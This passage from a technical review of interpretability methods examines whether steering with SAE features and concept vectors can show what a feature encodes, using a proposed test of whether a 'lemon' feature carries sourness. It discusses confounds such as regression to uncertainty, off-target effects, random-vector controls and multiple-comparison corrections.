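The two papers partly disagree about what the direction represents. Tagliabue and colleagues report that it responds to harm directed at the model but not to a user's suffering. Ferrara's measurements support this in some early and middle layers and contradict it in the late ones.

### Whole words and single features

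Judgements of similarity can appear to rely on sensory information when they don't. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the activity of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to predict which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for older word vectors and 33 per cent by chance. People saw pictures, so colour and shape could have influenced their choices. But knowing that a lemon and a lime are both fruit is enough to pick a hammer as the odd one out.

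Even a truly sensory arrangement would not show where the sensation lies. Suppose a model gives lemon, vinegar and bread their own directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, all at right angles to one another and to the sourness direction $s$. A separate sourness feature adds $2s$ for lemon, $1.5s$ for vinegar and nothing for bread. With all directions at length 1, the cosine between the activity for lemon and for vinegar is

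$$\frac{(d_1 + 2s)\cdot(d_2 + 1.5s)}{\sqrt{1 + 2^2}\,\sqrt{1 + 1.5^2}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{3.25}} \approx 0.74,$$

while both have a cosine of 0 with bread. RSA would find a human-like arrangement by sourness, although the lemon direction contains none. It would find much the same arrangement if the sourness were part of the lemon direction itself.

The predictors that infer taste or smell from a word's vector have the same limit. They use everything the vector contains, so they can't show whether a single feature carries a sensation. Tagliabue and colleagues looked at individual features for pain in a preliminary check of SAEs for three models, and found that features labelled "pain and suffering" often represented something else. The sensory features that Chlapanis and colleagues found in Gemma follow people's ratings, but a feature for edible things could do that too. There is good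 evidence that models hold sensory information about words, but much weaker evidence that the feature for one concept, such as a lemon, contains it.

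## Telling a feature's content from the disturbance caused by steering

Steering seems to be the most direct way to find out what a feature contains, but it also disturbs the model. For example, one can raise the lemon feature, ask the model about a glass of milk, and see whether it describes the milk as sour. Raising the feature can push the residual stream to values that ordinary text seldom produces. The later layers weren't trained on such values, so the model may give odd answers to all sorts of questions. A changed answer about milk could therefore come from sourness in the feature or from this disturbance.

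Steering can severely disrupt a model's output. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered SAE features to make open models refuse more requests. At one layer, they discarded about 24 per cent of the outputs as broken because they were shorter than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or were extremely improbable as text. A filter like this catches obvious failures, but it can miss cases where the model still writes fluently and is less confident across all its answers.

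### Regression to uncertainty

Suppose an experimenter asks a question that allows only YES or NO as an answer. The gap between the two logits,

$$g = \text{logit}(\text{YES}) - \text{logit}(\text{NO}),$$

measures the model's confidence. It is strongly positive for a firm YES and strongly negative for a firm NO. If steering makes the model less certain in general, it pulls every gap towards zero. In the simplest case, it multiplies all gaps by the same number $k$ between 0 and 1, and each question shifts by

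$$\Delta = kg - g = -(1-k)\,g.$$

When steering shrinks the gap between the model's YES and NO logits, every question that it used to answer with NO moves towards YES, whatever the question is about. This is regression to uncertainty. Suppose the YES logit for "Is milk sour?" starts 4 below the NO logit, and steering with the lemon feature halves that gap. The probability of YES, as a share of the two answers, then rises from 1.8 to 11.9 per cent. A bicycle feature that disturbed the model equally would cause the same rise, so the rise alone doesn't show that the lemon feature encodes sourness.

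### Emotion steering in Qwen3

A 2026 experiment with two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, shows how many controls this problem requires. The experimenter made emotion vectors from stories, following the method of Sofroniew and colleagues, and chose five pleasant ones, such as "blissful" and "serene", and five unpleasant ones, such as "terrified" and "hurt". The experimenter then added each one to the residual stream about two thirds of the way through the model, scaled to at most 10 per cent of the stream's usual length.

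Six target questions asked whether the model has subjective experience, is feeling something right now, has genuine desires, can fare well or badly, has reliable access to its own inner states, and is doing well. The main control was a set of 20 factual questions, ten with the answer NO ("Is the Earth flat?") and ten with the answer YES. The effect of a vector is the average shift on the target questions $T$ minus the average shift on the factual questions $F$:

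$$E = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in T} \Delta_q - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{q \in F} \Delta_q.$$

The three most strongly pleasant vectors raised the gap on questions about subjective experience and current feeling by about 6 to 8 more than on the factual questions in the smaller model, and by about 8 to 12 more in the larger one. Unpleasant vectors had less consistent effects. In the larger model, they lowered the gap for "Are you doing well right now?" by 5 to 10 relative to the controls, but several still raised the gap for subjective experience. Flattening alone would not explain why pleasant and unpleasant vectors have different effects. These results concern how the models describe themselves and do not show that they feel anything.

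The factual questions alone can't rule out regression to uncertainty, because half of them have the answer YES. Suppose half of them have a gap of +10 and half a gap of −10, the target questions all start at −10, and steering shrinks every gap by 40 per cent. The factual questions' shifts of −4 and +4 average to zero, while every target question moves by +4. This gives $E = 4$, although the vector has added nothing about experience.

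The experimenter therefore plotted the shift on each control question against its starting gap and fitted a straight line. In both models, the line sloped downwards, as expected from regression to uncertainty. Most of the target questions lay well above the line, so their answers moved further towards YES than their starting gaps would explain. This is the study's best evidence that the content of the vectors matters, but it depends on the assumption that a model loses confidence at the same rate on a question about itself as on one about the shape of the Earth.

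Even so, the overall effect was not statistically significant, with $p \approx 0.09$ for the smaller model and $p \approx 0.13$ for the larger one. The test had little power because there were only six target questions. The ten vectors also add less information than ten unrelated ones would, since "blissful", "ecstatic" and "euphoric" mean nearly the same thing.

The experimenter also steered with other vectors. Some stood for states such as vindication or scepticism, which are more a judgement of a situation than a feeling. One was a random vector of the same length, and one was the average of all the emotion vectors. The results differed between the two models:

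| Ten emotion vectors compared with | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for judgements | Clearly larger effect | No clear difference |
| A random vector | No significant difference | Clearly larger effect |
| The average emotion vector | Slightly larger, marginal | No clear difference |

A general disturbance could therefore still explain the effect in the smaller model. Steering the larger model with a random vector is not enough to produce the effect, but a vector for scepticism may produce it about as well as one for terror.

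In the smaller model, the emotion vectors had larger effects than the vectors for judgements but, oddly, not larger than a random vector. Any single random vector overlaps with some meaningful directions by chance, so its effect could be unusually large or small. Testing ninety-nine random vectors would show how much these effects vary. An emotion vector that was no different from them would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest effect. Even then, the random vectors could disturb the model too little to be a fair control, because a model may react less to directions along which its activity rarely varies. A fairer comparison would use vectors for unrelated topics, such as tax law or the weather, made from stories in the same way and scaled to the same length.

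### Having a body and tasting food

Four more questions were about the model but not about experience: whether it has a physical body, was created by a company, is a language model, and can physically taste food. The answers to these were supposed to hardly move, but on average they moved about 48 per cent as far as the answers to the target questions in the smaller model and 29 per cent as far in the larger one. The outliers included the question about a body in the smaller model and the one about taste in the larger.

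One explanation is that the control failed. A Qwen model normally answers NO to both questions, so any loss of confidence moves both answers towards YES. Another is that the emotion vectors contain bodily content, which is plausible because the stories they were derived from include physical sensations. The experimenter suggests a third possibility, that the vectors move the model from its usual assistant role towards a human-like speaker. In the training text, those who describe themselves as blissful or terrified are nearly always people, who have bodies and can taste food.

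The other two questions don't help to choose between these explanations. A human speaker would deny being a language model, so if the model is answering as a human would, that answer should move towards NO. But a model normally answers YES, so regression to uncertainty would also move the answer towards NO.

New questions could separate the explanations. All of them should normally get a NO with about the same confidence, so that flattening moves them equally. Any further shift then depends on the explanation:

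| Question | Human-like speaker | Bodily content |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have a physical body? | Further shift | Further shift |
| Did you go to school as a child? | Further shift | None |
| Can a teapot taste food? | None | Further shift |
| Is a teapot older than the Moon? | None | None |

The prediction for the teapot's taste is the least certain, because bodily content might affect only what the model says about itself or about living things. Comparing emotions would also help. Stories about terror probably mention racing hearts more often than stories about contentment, so if the vectors carry bodily content, steering with "terrified" should change the answer to the question about a body more than steering with "content" does.

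The result for taste fits a human-like speaker better, because someone writing about terror or bliss often describes the heart, hands and breath but has little reason to mention the taste of food. The result for the body could have either cause, or it could be regression to uncertainty.

### How often steering misses its target

Few demonstrations of steering measure its side effects. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) did so for MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They selected SAE features with clear descriptions and added one feature's direction at a time to the residual stream at every token. For each feature, they generated reports on 7,906 X-ray studies. Another language model then compared the steered and unsteered reports and scored how much the content had changed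 on the feature's own topic and on everything else.

When used for steering, no feature changed only its own topic in more than 11.3 per cent of the reports. In about 35 per cent of all cases, steering changed nothing visible. When it did change something, the change was more often outside the feature's topic than within it. Some features altered other content in more than half of the reports while hardly affecting their own topic. One of these was supposed to be about phoning a doctor immediately with a finding, but steering with it added findings of a small lung collapse and fluid around the left lung to one report.

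However, an off-target change can reflect a real association. When Bouzid and colleagues raised the feature for fluid around the lungs, a possible partial collapse of lung tissue also appeared in one report, and this condition often accompanies such fluid. If they had steered with a lemon feature, their scoring would have counted sourness as an off-target change. Their count of off-target changes therefore includes both associations and disturbance, although they say most of the changes did not reflect such associations.

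Reversing the steering could help to separate a feature's content from the disturbance. If adding the lemon direction makes the model describe a food as more sour, subtracting it should make the model describe the food as less sour, whereas a general loss of confidence should have much the same effect in both directions. Yoghurt would be a better test than milk, since its sourness can go up or down. Bouzid and colleagues found that features with large on-target effects when raised also had large ones when lowered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But their scores record only the size of a change, so this correlation doesn't show that the changes reversed direction.

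Steering strength also complicates the interpretation, because the same feature can produce different outputs at different strengths. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports steering tests on Llama 3.1 8B with published SAEs. Given the words "My favorite sport is", the unsteered model continued with baseball. With a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, it wrote about soccer, and it wrote about tennis only when the coefficient was raised to 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee changed the favourite drink it named from a margarita to coffee at a coefficient of 5, but to hot tea at 6 and 8, and the grammar began to deteriorate at 8. A feature described as "references to pigeons and airborne topics" produced the American robin at all three strengths shown.

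These examples are less systematic than the X-ray study. Each is a single sampled continuation, so soccer could be due to chance. Measuring the probability of "tennis" at many strengths would show whether that probability rises steadily. Still, anyone who tests a lemon feature at only one strength could get the equivalent of soccer or tea and mistake it for an association with lemons.

A wrong label can also make a model seem to associate unrelated concepts. One late-layer feature that Ronge and colleagues tested was labeled "references to coffee" but was also active on the word "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature evidently tracks the letters "coff", but someone who trusted the label might conclude that the model associates coffee with death.

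Concept vectors have no labels to get wrong, but they too work unevenly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour in a chat version of Llama 2. A vector comes from many pairs of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. If $a_i$ is the difference in activity within pair $i$ and $v$ is the resulting vector, their agreement is

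$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(a_i, v).$$

Steering was more reliable when this agreement was high. If it is low, the examples have little in common, and their average may not represent any one thing. An experimenter could compute the agreement for a lemon vector before steering with that vector.

Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. A change in taste that appears with only one version of a lemon vector could therefore come from the texts used to build that version. The change would be better evidence of an association if separate vectors built from recipes, gardening books and dialogues all produced it.

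### Readable information that steering cannot use

Steering sometimes has no effect even though the model has the relevant information. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that a trained probe could read a concept in every layer of Gemma 2 2B with more than 93 per cent accuracy, but steering in the early layers did nothing.

Billa's explanation is that steering with a concept vector works when the model's output weights would translate the vector into the right words. To measure this, one applies the output weights directly to the activity $h_\ell$ in layer $\ell$, as if the later layers did not exist. The measure is the share of prompts for which the correct next token $t_i$ already comes out on top:

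$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\Big\{\, i : \arg\max_{v}\,\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i \Big\}\Big|.$$

Here $W_U$ contains the output directions of all tokens, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output. Across 24 concepts and five models, a concept's highest share in any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. Steering worked well for continents but hardly at all for concepts such as whether a number is odd. Part of the correlation comes from concepts for which both the share and the steering effect are near zero, and without these it fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

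Billa also compared the benefit of steering (the rise in the probability of the intended word) with its damage (the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts). For sequences such as the days of the week, the ratio of benefit to damage was 1.31 in layer 24 of 26 and zero in the middle layer.

This makes it harder to test for associations. Steering is most efficient close to the output, where a lemon vector containing some sourness can make the word "sour" more likely. That result is little evidence that the model's representation of milk has changed. Changes in earlier layers would be more informative because the model still has to process them, but steering there often has no effect. Finding no sourness in those layers is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such association. The best layer also depends on the task. Billa's tests used single-word answers, whereas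 Ronge and colleagues got their best results in the middle layers, with SAE features and longer texts.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, show the difference between reading and steering on a larger scale. AxBench is a benchmark built around 500 concepts and the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For detection, the score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model rates the output from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. These were the average results in early 2025:

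| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Concept vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The prompting row uses a language model as the judge for detection and an added instruction for steering. Probes were among the best methods for detection but steered worse than SAE features. Using labelled texts to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. So even if a direction predicts sourness ratings, adding it may not make a model treat things as sour. For every method that adds a vector, stronger steering also made the model worse at following instructions.

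The SAE features score low partly because their labels tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. The scores also come from small, old models, so they don't show how newer methods compare. But the advantage of concept vectors over SAE features complicates the lemon question, because it may come partly from associations the vectors pick up from the texts used to build them.

### What a model reports about an added vector

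Researchers can also ask a model to report the effects of steering. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this with concept injection, adding a concept vector to the model's activity and asking whether it detected an injected thought. He made one vector by subtracting the activity on ordinary text from the activity on the same text in capital letters. When he injected it, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to the word "LOUD" or "SHOUTING", so it described a vector for a way of writing in terms of sound. The model gave correct reports like this in only about 20 per cent of trials, even at the best layer and strength.

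A general loss of confidence could produce some of the models' claims to notice something. The experimenter who steered the Qwen3 models had earlier found that concept injection makes open models less confident in answering NO, even to unrelated questions. Answering YES to the question about injected thoughts is therefore weak evidence that a model noticed the injection. Naming the right concept is much better evidence, since a loss of confidence would not favor "loud" over any other word. But the vector could also make "loud" more likely directly, without the model first detecting anything unusual in its own activity.

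Even an accurate report would not show where the loudness comes from. People often call typing in capitals "shouting", and the training text must contain many complaints about it. A model could learn that convention as a link between words, which would be enough to explain the report on the sceptical view. The other two views can also explain it, because the direction for capitals could contain some loudness or a later layer could add it.

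A model's failure to report anything is even weaker evidence, as Ferrara's experiments with the pain direction showed. An indirect question would be more informative than asking the model to describe its thoughts. For example, one could inject the vector for capital letters while the model rates the loudness of a closing door, then compare that rating with the ones it gives under vectors for italics or French text. The model should also rate the brightness of a lamp and the weight of a suitcase. If these ratings rise as much as the one for the door, the vector probably encodes general emphasis rather than anything specific to sound.

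## A test that would tell the three views apart

The first two views differ on where sourness is located in the model. The sceptical view is about whether the association with sourness follows how people write or how things taste. These are separate questions, so no single measurement can decide among the three views. A useful test has to vary the location and the wording independently, in an open model with a published SAE.

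### Matched concepts and neutral sentences

Lemons and pears both grow on trees and appear in recipes and still lifes, but only lemons are sour. Lemons are also yellower and turn up in tea and cleaning products, so one pair is not enough to isolate sourness. Twenty pairs, such as rhubarb and celery or tamarind and dates, would make it unlikely that some other difference always accompanies sourness. The two words in each pair should also be about equally common, because an SAE may have no feature for a rare word.

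The Lancaster norms don't rate sourness, so the test needs other ratings. These could come from a food taste database that Christophe Martin and colleagues published in 2014, which *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) cites. Chemical measurements don't depend on anyone's use of words, but they are better as a check on the ratings than as a replacement because they don't always match taste. *Epicure* (2026) compared taste axes in vectors for food ingredients with laboratory measurements. Positions on the sweet axis correlated with sugar content at 0.41, and those on the salty axis with sodium at only 0.29, partly because foods such as bread contain a lot of sodium without tasting salty. Acidity can also differ from taste. Cola has about the same pH as vinegar, but its sugar hides the acid.

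The list should include foods whose taste doesn't match how people write about them. "Sour grapes" is a common phrase, but most grapes are sweet. Tamarind is sour, but people seldom write about its sourness.

The next step is to find the lemon feature using sentences that never mention taste. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B for SAE features that control emotions and literary techniques, and their way of writing examples could be used here. They wrote the examples by hand because text from the model under study would reflect how that model represents each emotion. For two of the techniques, they wrote 24 pairs of passages with the same content in two styles and kept emotion words out of both versions.

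A pair for lemons could be "The customs officer counted the lemons twice" and the same sentence with "pears". With $n$ such pairs, the average difference in activity at the name of the fruit is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(\text{lemon}_i) - h(\text{pear}_i)\right].$$

Everything the two sentences share cancels, so if $v$ still contains sourness, the model added it when processing "lemons". The SAE's lemon feature should be active on the lemon sentences, inactive on the pear sentences, and equally selective on new pairs.

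Presa and Oliveira checked their candidate features in three stages. They first multiplied a feature's direction by the model's output weights and listed the 25 words it promotes most. A language model then rated from 1 to 10 how well the list matched the emotion. Finally, they steered the model with the feature and had five language models label the emotion in the resulting text, counting a text only if at least three agreed.

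The stages often gave different results. A feature that promotes "comedy" and "comedian" was rated 10 for amusement, but steering with it produced embarrassment in two of three texts. Another feature, which promotes vague words such as "atmospheric", was rated only 7, yet steering with it produced awe in all three texts. The feature most active on scenes of confusion promotes "street", "city" and "sidewalk", so it probably detects the setting. A supposed lemon feature could likewise be a feature for orchards or kitchens.

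The method has weaknesses that a lemon test should avoid. Presa and Oliveira used two to seven random seeds per test, and for some emotions they raised the steering strength until the feature passed. For envy, this increased the favourable judgements from five or six out of ten to eight. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and reporting the result on another would be safer.

### A direction for sourness

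The sourness direction has to come from other foods, or the test would be circular. *Semantic projection* (2018) used word vectors to build axes between opposites, such as from "small" and "tiny" to "large" and "huge". The median correlation between positions on these axes and people's ratings was 0.47 across 52 combinations of a category and a property. The median fell to 0.18 with only the "large" end of each scale, and to zero with only the "small" end. A direction built from sour foods alone would probably do badly too.

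A direction built from the words "sour" and "sweet" would also reflect their other uses, as in sour moods and sweet children. *Context Matters* (2019) instead takes the ends of a scale from within the topic. For sourness, one could subtract the model's representation of oil from that of vinegar, cabbage from sauerkraut, and milk from buttermilk, again using neutral sentences, and average the differences. The resulting direction $s$ should rank foods not used to build it roughly by their rated sourness. If it doesn't, a lack of overlap between $s$ and the lemon feature would not be evidence that the feature leaves out sourness.

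### Activity on sour things

The easiest thing to measure is whether the lemon feature is active on sentences about pickles or sour sweets that don't mention lemons. Each sentence needs a control on the same topic that doesn't involve sourness. For example, a sentence about olive oil could be the control for one about vinegar.

This measurement shows what the feature responds to but little about what it does. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested four combinations of model and SAE by switching off one feature at a time and checking whether the output changed in the predicted direction. Predictions based on how the feature's activity varied with the output were right in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. That is worse than tossing a coin, probably in part because the method used only the last token and so predicted no change from features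 active elsewhere. Predictions based on the gradient, which is the local slope of the output with respect to the model's activity, were right in 91 to 97 per cent.

### Overlap compared with co-occurrence

The next measurement is the cosine between each food's feature and $s$, for about 60 foods that played no part in building $s$. To test the sceptical view, one also needs a measure of how often each food's name appears near the word "sour", relative to chance:

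$$t(w) = \log\frac{p(w,\text{sour})}{p(w)\,p(\text{sour})}.$$

If the cosines only reflect these appearances, they should tell us nothing more about people's ratings once we know $t$. The partial correlation measures what they add. With $h$ for the human ratings and $c$ for the cosines,

$$r_{hc\cdot t} = \frac{r_{hc} - r_{ht}\,r_{ct}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ht}^2)(1-r_{ct}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the ratings correlate with the cosines at 0.6 and with co-occurrence at 0.5, and the cosines correlate with co-occurrence at 0.7. The partial correlation between ratings and cosines, controlling for co-occurrence, is then $0.25/0.62 \approx 0.40$. This is about three standard errors above zero with 60 foods but less than two with 20, so a short list of fruit would be too small for the test.

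A clear result would count against only the simplest sceptical view, because a model can also learn about sourness from text that never uses the word.

The test should also repeat the calculation with the model's whole activity at each food's name. If the whole activity follows the ratings but the feature's direction doesn't, sourness is present alongside the feature rather than in it.

### Steering a neutral object

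The prompt for the steering test is a question about whether an undescribed drink in a plain cup is more likely sour or sweet. The gap between the logits for the two answers should be near zero before steering, so that a shift toward either answer can't be explained by the model becoming less certain. Steering should apply only to the words for the drink, because steering at the answer position could directly make the word "sour" more likely.

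The test still needs random vectors as a control, because a model may give a default answer whenever it is disturbed. When Presa and Oliveira steered with a randomly chosen feature, their judges labelled six of seven texts "confusion". The texts were incoherent, and "confusion" was the closest option on the judges' list.

Adding different doses of the lemon direction can help separate the first two views. Suppose the lemon direction has a cosine of 0.3 with sourness. Doses of 1, 2 and 4 then add 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 units of sourness, and negative doses subtract the same amounts. In the earlier chain from lemon to sour, a later unit adds $\text{ReLU}(d \cdot h - 1)$ of sourness instead. For a drink with no lemon in it, the same doses add 0, 1 and 3, and negative doses do nothing. If subtracting the lemon feature made this drink less sour, that would favour a shared direction. Real networks are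 messier, so the shape of the dose-response curve is supporting evidence at most.

### Subtracting the overlap

The strongest evidence about location comes from the removal test outlined earlier, which repeats the steering without the lemon direction's sourness component. For a sourness direction of any length, the remainder is

$$d' = d - \frac{d \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\,s.$$

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran this test on associations they had trained into a model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 invented documents about a character with two traits, mixed with ordinary web text. For a character who loves owls and acacia trees, they steered the model towards owls and asked for its favourite tree. It named the acacia in up to 60 per cent of answers, but never without steering or without training on the documents. After they removed the acacia direction from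 the owl steering vector, the figure was 70 per cent. For two other characters, the same kind of removal lowered the figure from 90 to 80 per cent and from 70 to 60 per cent.

So at least some associations survive without the overlap, as the linked-features view predicts. But the figures are rough, because each condition had only ten answers, so a single answer changes a figure by 10 points, and each figure is the highest over all 32 layers and every strength tried. Also, the habits are preferences and ways of behaving, which a model may handle differently from the taste of a fruit.

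Removing a component also shortens the vector. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), if the removed part holds a share $\varepsilon$ of the squared length, the remainder has $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ of the original length. For a cosine of 0.3, $\varepsilon$ is 0.09 and the remainder keeps 95 per cent of its length, a negligible change. For an SAE feature that merges lemon and sourness equally, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the remainder keeps only 71 per cent. The shorter vector could then explain a weaker effect, so the test should also include steering with the whole lemon feature at the reduced length.

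A model may have several directions for sourness, as Claude has for each emotion. With estimates of them as the columns of a matrix $S$, one can remove them all together:

$$d' = d - S(S^{\top}S)^{-1}S^{\top}d.$$

Removing too much would also remove the concept of a lemon. Hahm and colleagues checked for this problem and found that their reduced vectors still produced the intended habit in every answer. The equivalent check here is whether the model still writes about lemons when steered with $d'$.

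The result also depends on the layer. Suppose layer 5 links lemons to sourness, and an SAE at layer 12 finds one feature that contains both. At layer 12, the test would favour a shared direction, although the model computed the link seven layers earlier. Running the test at several layers would show this, because subtraction would leave the effect intact before layer 5 and remove it afterwards.

### What each view predicts

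The table adds a free-listing task, in which the model lists properties of a fruit and the prompt doesn't mention taste.

| Measurement | Associations in the concept's direction | Separate features linked by computation | Word associations without grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on sour things other than lemons | Some, if the overlap is large enough | None | Depends on shared contexts, so oil may do as well as vinegar |
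| Overlap with sourness across held-out foods | Predicts ratings beyond co-occurrence | Near zero for features, but not for whole-word activity | Predicts ratings no better than co-occurrence |
| Steering a neutral drink | More sour with positive doses, less sour with negative ones | More sour with positive doses, little change with negative ones | More sour, with similar shifts towards other frequent companions of the word |
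| Steering after subtraction | Little effect left | Most of the effect left | No prediction |
| Free listing | "Sour" in most contexts | "Sour" mainly when the context is eating | Frequent companions of the word, such as "tree" or "tea" |

All three views predict that a positive dose of the lemon feature makes the drink more sour, so the most obvious experiment can't tell them apart. They also all predict that "sour" will appear in a list of a lemon's properties, because the words "lemon" and "sour" often appear together. The listing task is informative only for foods such as tamarind and grapes. If the features don't overlap, that result fits both the linked-features view and the sceptical one, and the whole-word activity is needed to distinguish them.

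No result in the table could show that a model's representation of sourness is grounded in taste, but a comparison could show how an ungrounded association behaves. Following Hahm and colleagues, one could train the model on documents that describe an invented fruit as sour. The model's association between that fruit and sourness would certainly come from text. If the tests then gave the same pattern of results for lemons as for the invented fruit, the sceptic would have no reason to change position.

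### An example with invented numbers

In this example, the lemon feature has a cosine of 0.3 with sourness, and the steering dose is the same throughout. The numbers are invented. They show, for three possible outcomes, the logit for "sour" minus the logit for "sweet", averaged over many questions about the drink.

| Condition | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
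| Lemon feature | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Highest of 99 random vectors | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Lemon feature with the overlap subtracted | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Subtracted part alone | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The model chooses "sour" 52 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 85 per cent of the time when it is 1.7. Anyone who measured only these two conditions would report the same success in every column.

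In outcome C, at least one random vector has a larger effect than the lemon feature, so there may be nothing to explain. The other rows matter only if the lemon feature has a clearly larger effect than the random vectors.

In outcome A, steering with the lemon feature raises the gap by 1.6, and steering with the overlap subtracted raises it by 1.3. About 81 per cent of the effect remains, which favours a link through later computation. If each of the two effects has an independent standard error of 0.2, their difference of 0.3 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$, so the 19 per cent drop may be noise and the overlap may contribute nothing.

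In outcome B, subtraction leaves an effect of only 0.1, while the removed part alone produces an effect of 1.5. We would expect this pattern if the direction is shared. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern also appeared with the difference vector $v$, which doesn't depend on an SAE that may have merged two features.

### Searching 16,000 features

The more features an experimenter tests, the stricter the threshold for a finding should be. Suppose someone has no particular feature in mind and correlates all 16,000 features of a small SAE with sourness ratings for 200 foods. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 800 features would pass even if none had anything to do with taste.

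The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests, which for 16,000 features gives about 0.000003. With 200 foods, a correlation of 0.14 is significant if only one feature is tested, but the best of 16,000 features has to reach 0.32. With 60 foods, the correction raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.55.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Presa and Oliveira use for some of their comparisons, is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings instead of the chance of a single one. One sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, for the largest $k$ with

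$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

If 40 features pass at $q = 0.05$, the weakest of them must have a p-value below 0.000125, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 over 200 foods.

Knockoffs have the same aim, but a rare feature may be removed before they are applied. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* first reduced 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average activity, then selected 129 related to sentiment. A lemon feature is inactive on most text, so the first step would almost certainly discard it.

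Searching on one set of foods and testing on another is simpler. With 100 foods in each half, a single feature chosen on the first half needs a correlation of only 0.20 on the second to pass. Close relatives such as lemons and limes should go in the same half, because a feature that happens to fit one will fit the other too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selects features on one part of its data, tests them on another and compares them with control features that are active about equally often. A lemon test could use features for other uncommon foods as controls.

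The same caution applies to steering. Trying 32 layers at five strengths means running 160 tests, and reporting only the best result can make even an ineffective vector look effective. The random vectors should go through the same search, and the steering vector's best result should be compared with the best result from each of them.

### Descriptions in plain language

In all these measurements, the experimenter has to decide in advance to test for sourness. Some newer methods describe a model's activity in ordinary sentences, so they could reveal associations that nobody thought to test.

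Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activity vector $h$ into a short text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into a vector $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The share of variance they recover is

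$$1 - \frac{E\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{E\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activity. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

One could run the verbaliser on "lemons" and "pears" in the customs sentences and count how often each description mentions sourness. Descriptions can also be used to make steering vectors. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. Researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the related words to match, converted both descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. One could make a steering vector the same way by changing "sour" to "sweet" in a description of lemons. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes differences between vectors, so one could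 also get a description of the lemon vector minus the pear vector directly.

Descriptions of a model's activity may also reveal information that the model doesn't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and a book's period. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activity than from the text itself.

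The main danger is that the verbaliser, itself a language model, could detect the lemon in the activity and add the sour taste from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activity added nothing to what the verbaliser could get from the input text. The test therefore needs a comparison with a model that receives only the customs sentence and describes what is associated with "lemons".

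This doubt remains even when the reconstruction is good. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activity. Any reconstructor that has learned about fruit can identify a lemon from "a sour yellow fruit", whether or not the original activity contained sourness. Their argument applies to the training objective, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support their case studies with other methods. A mention of sourness would also need support from other methods.

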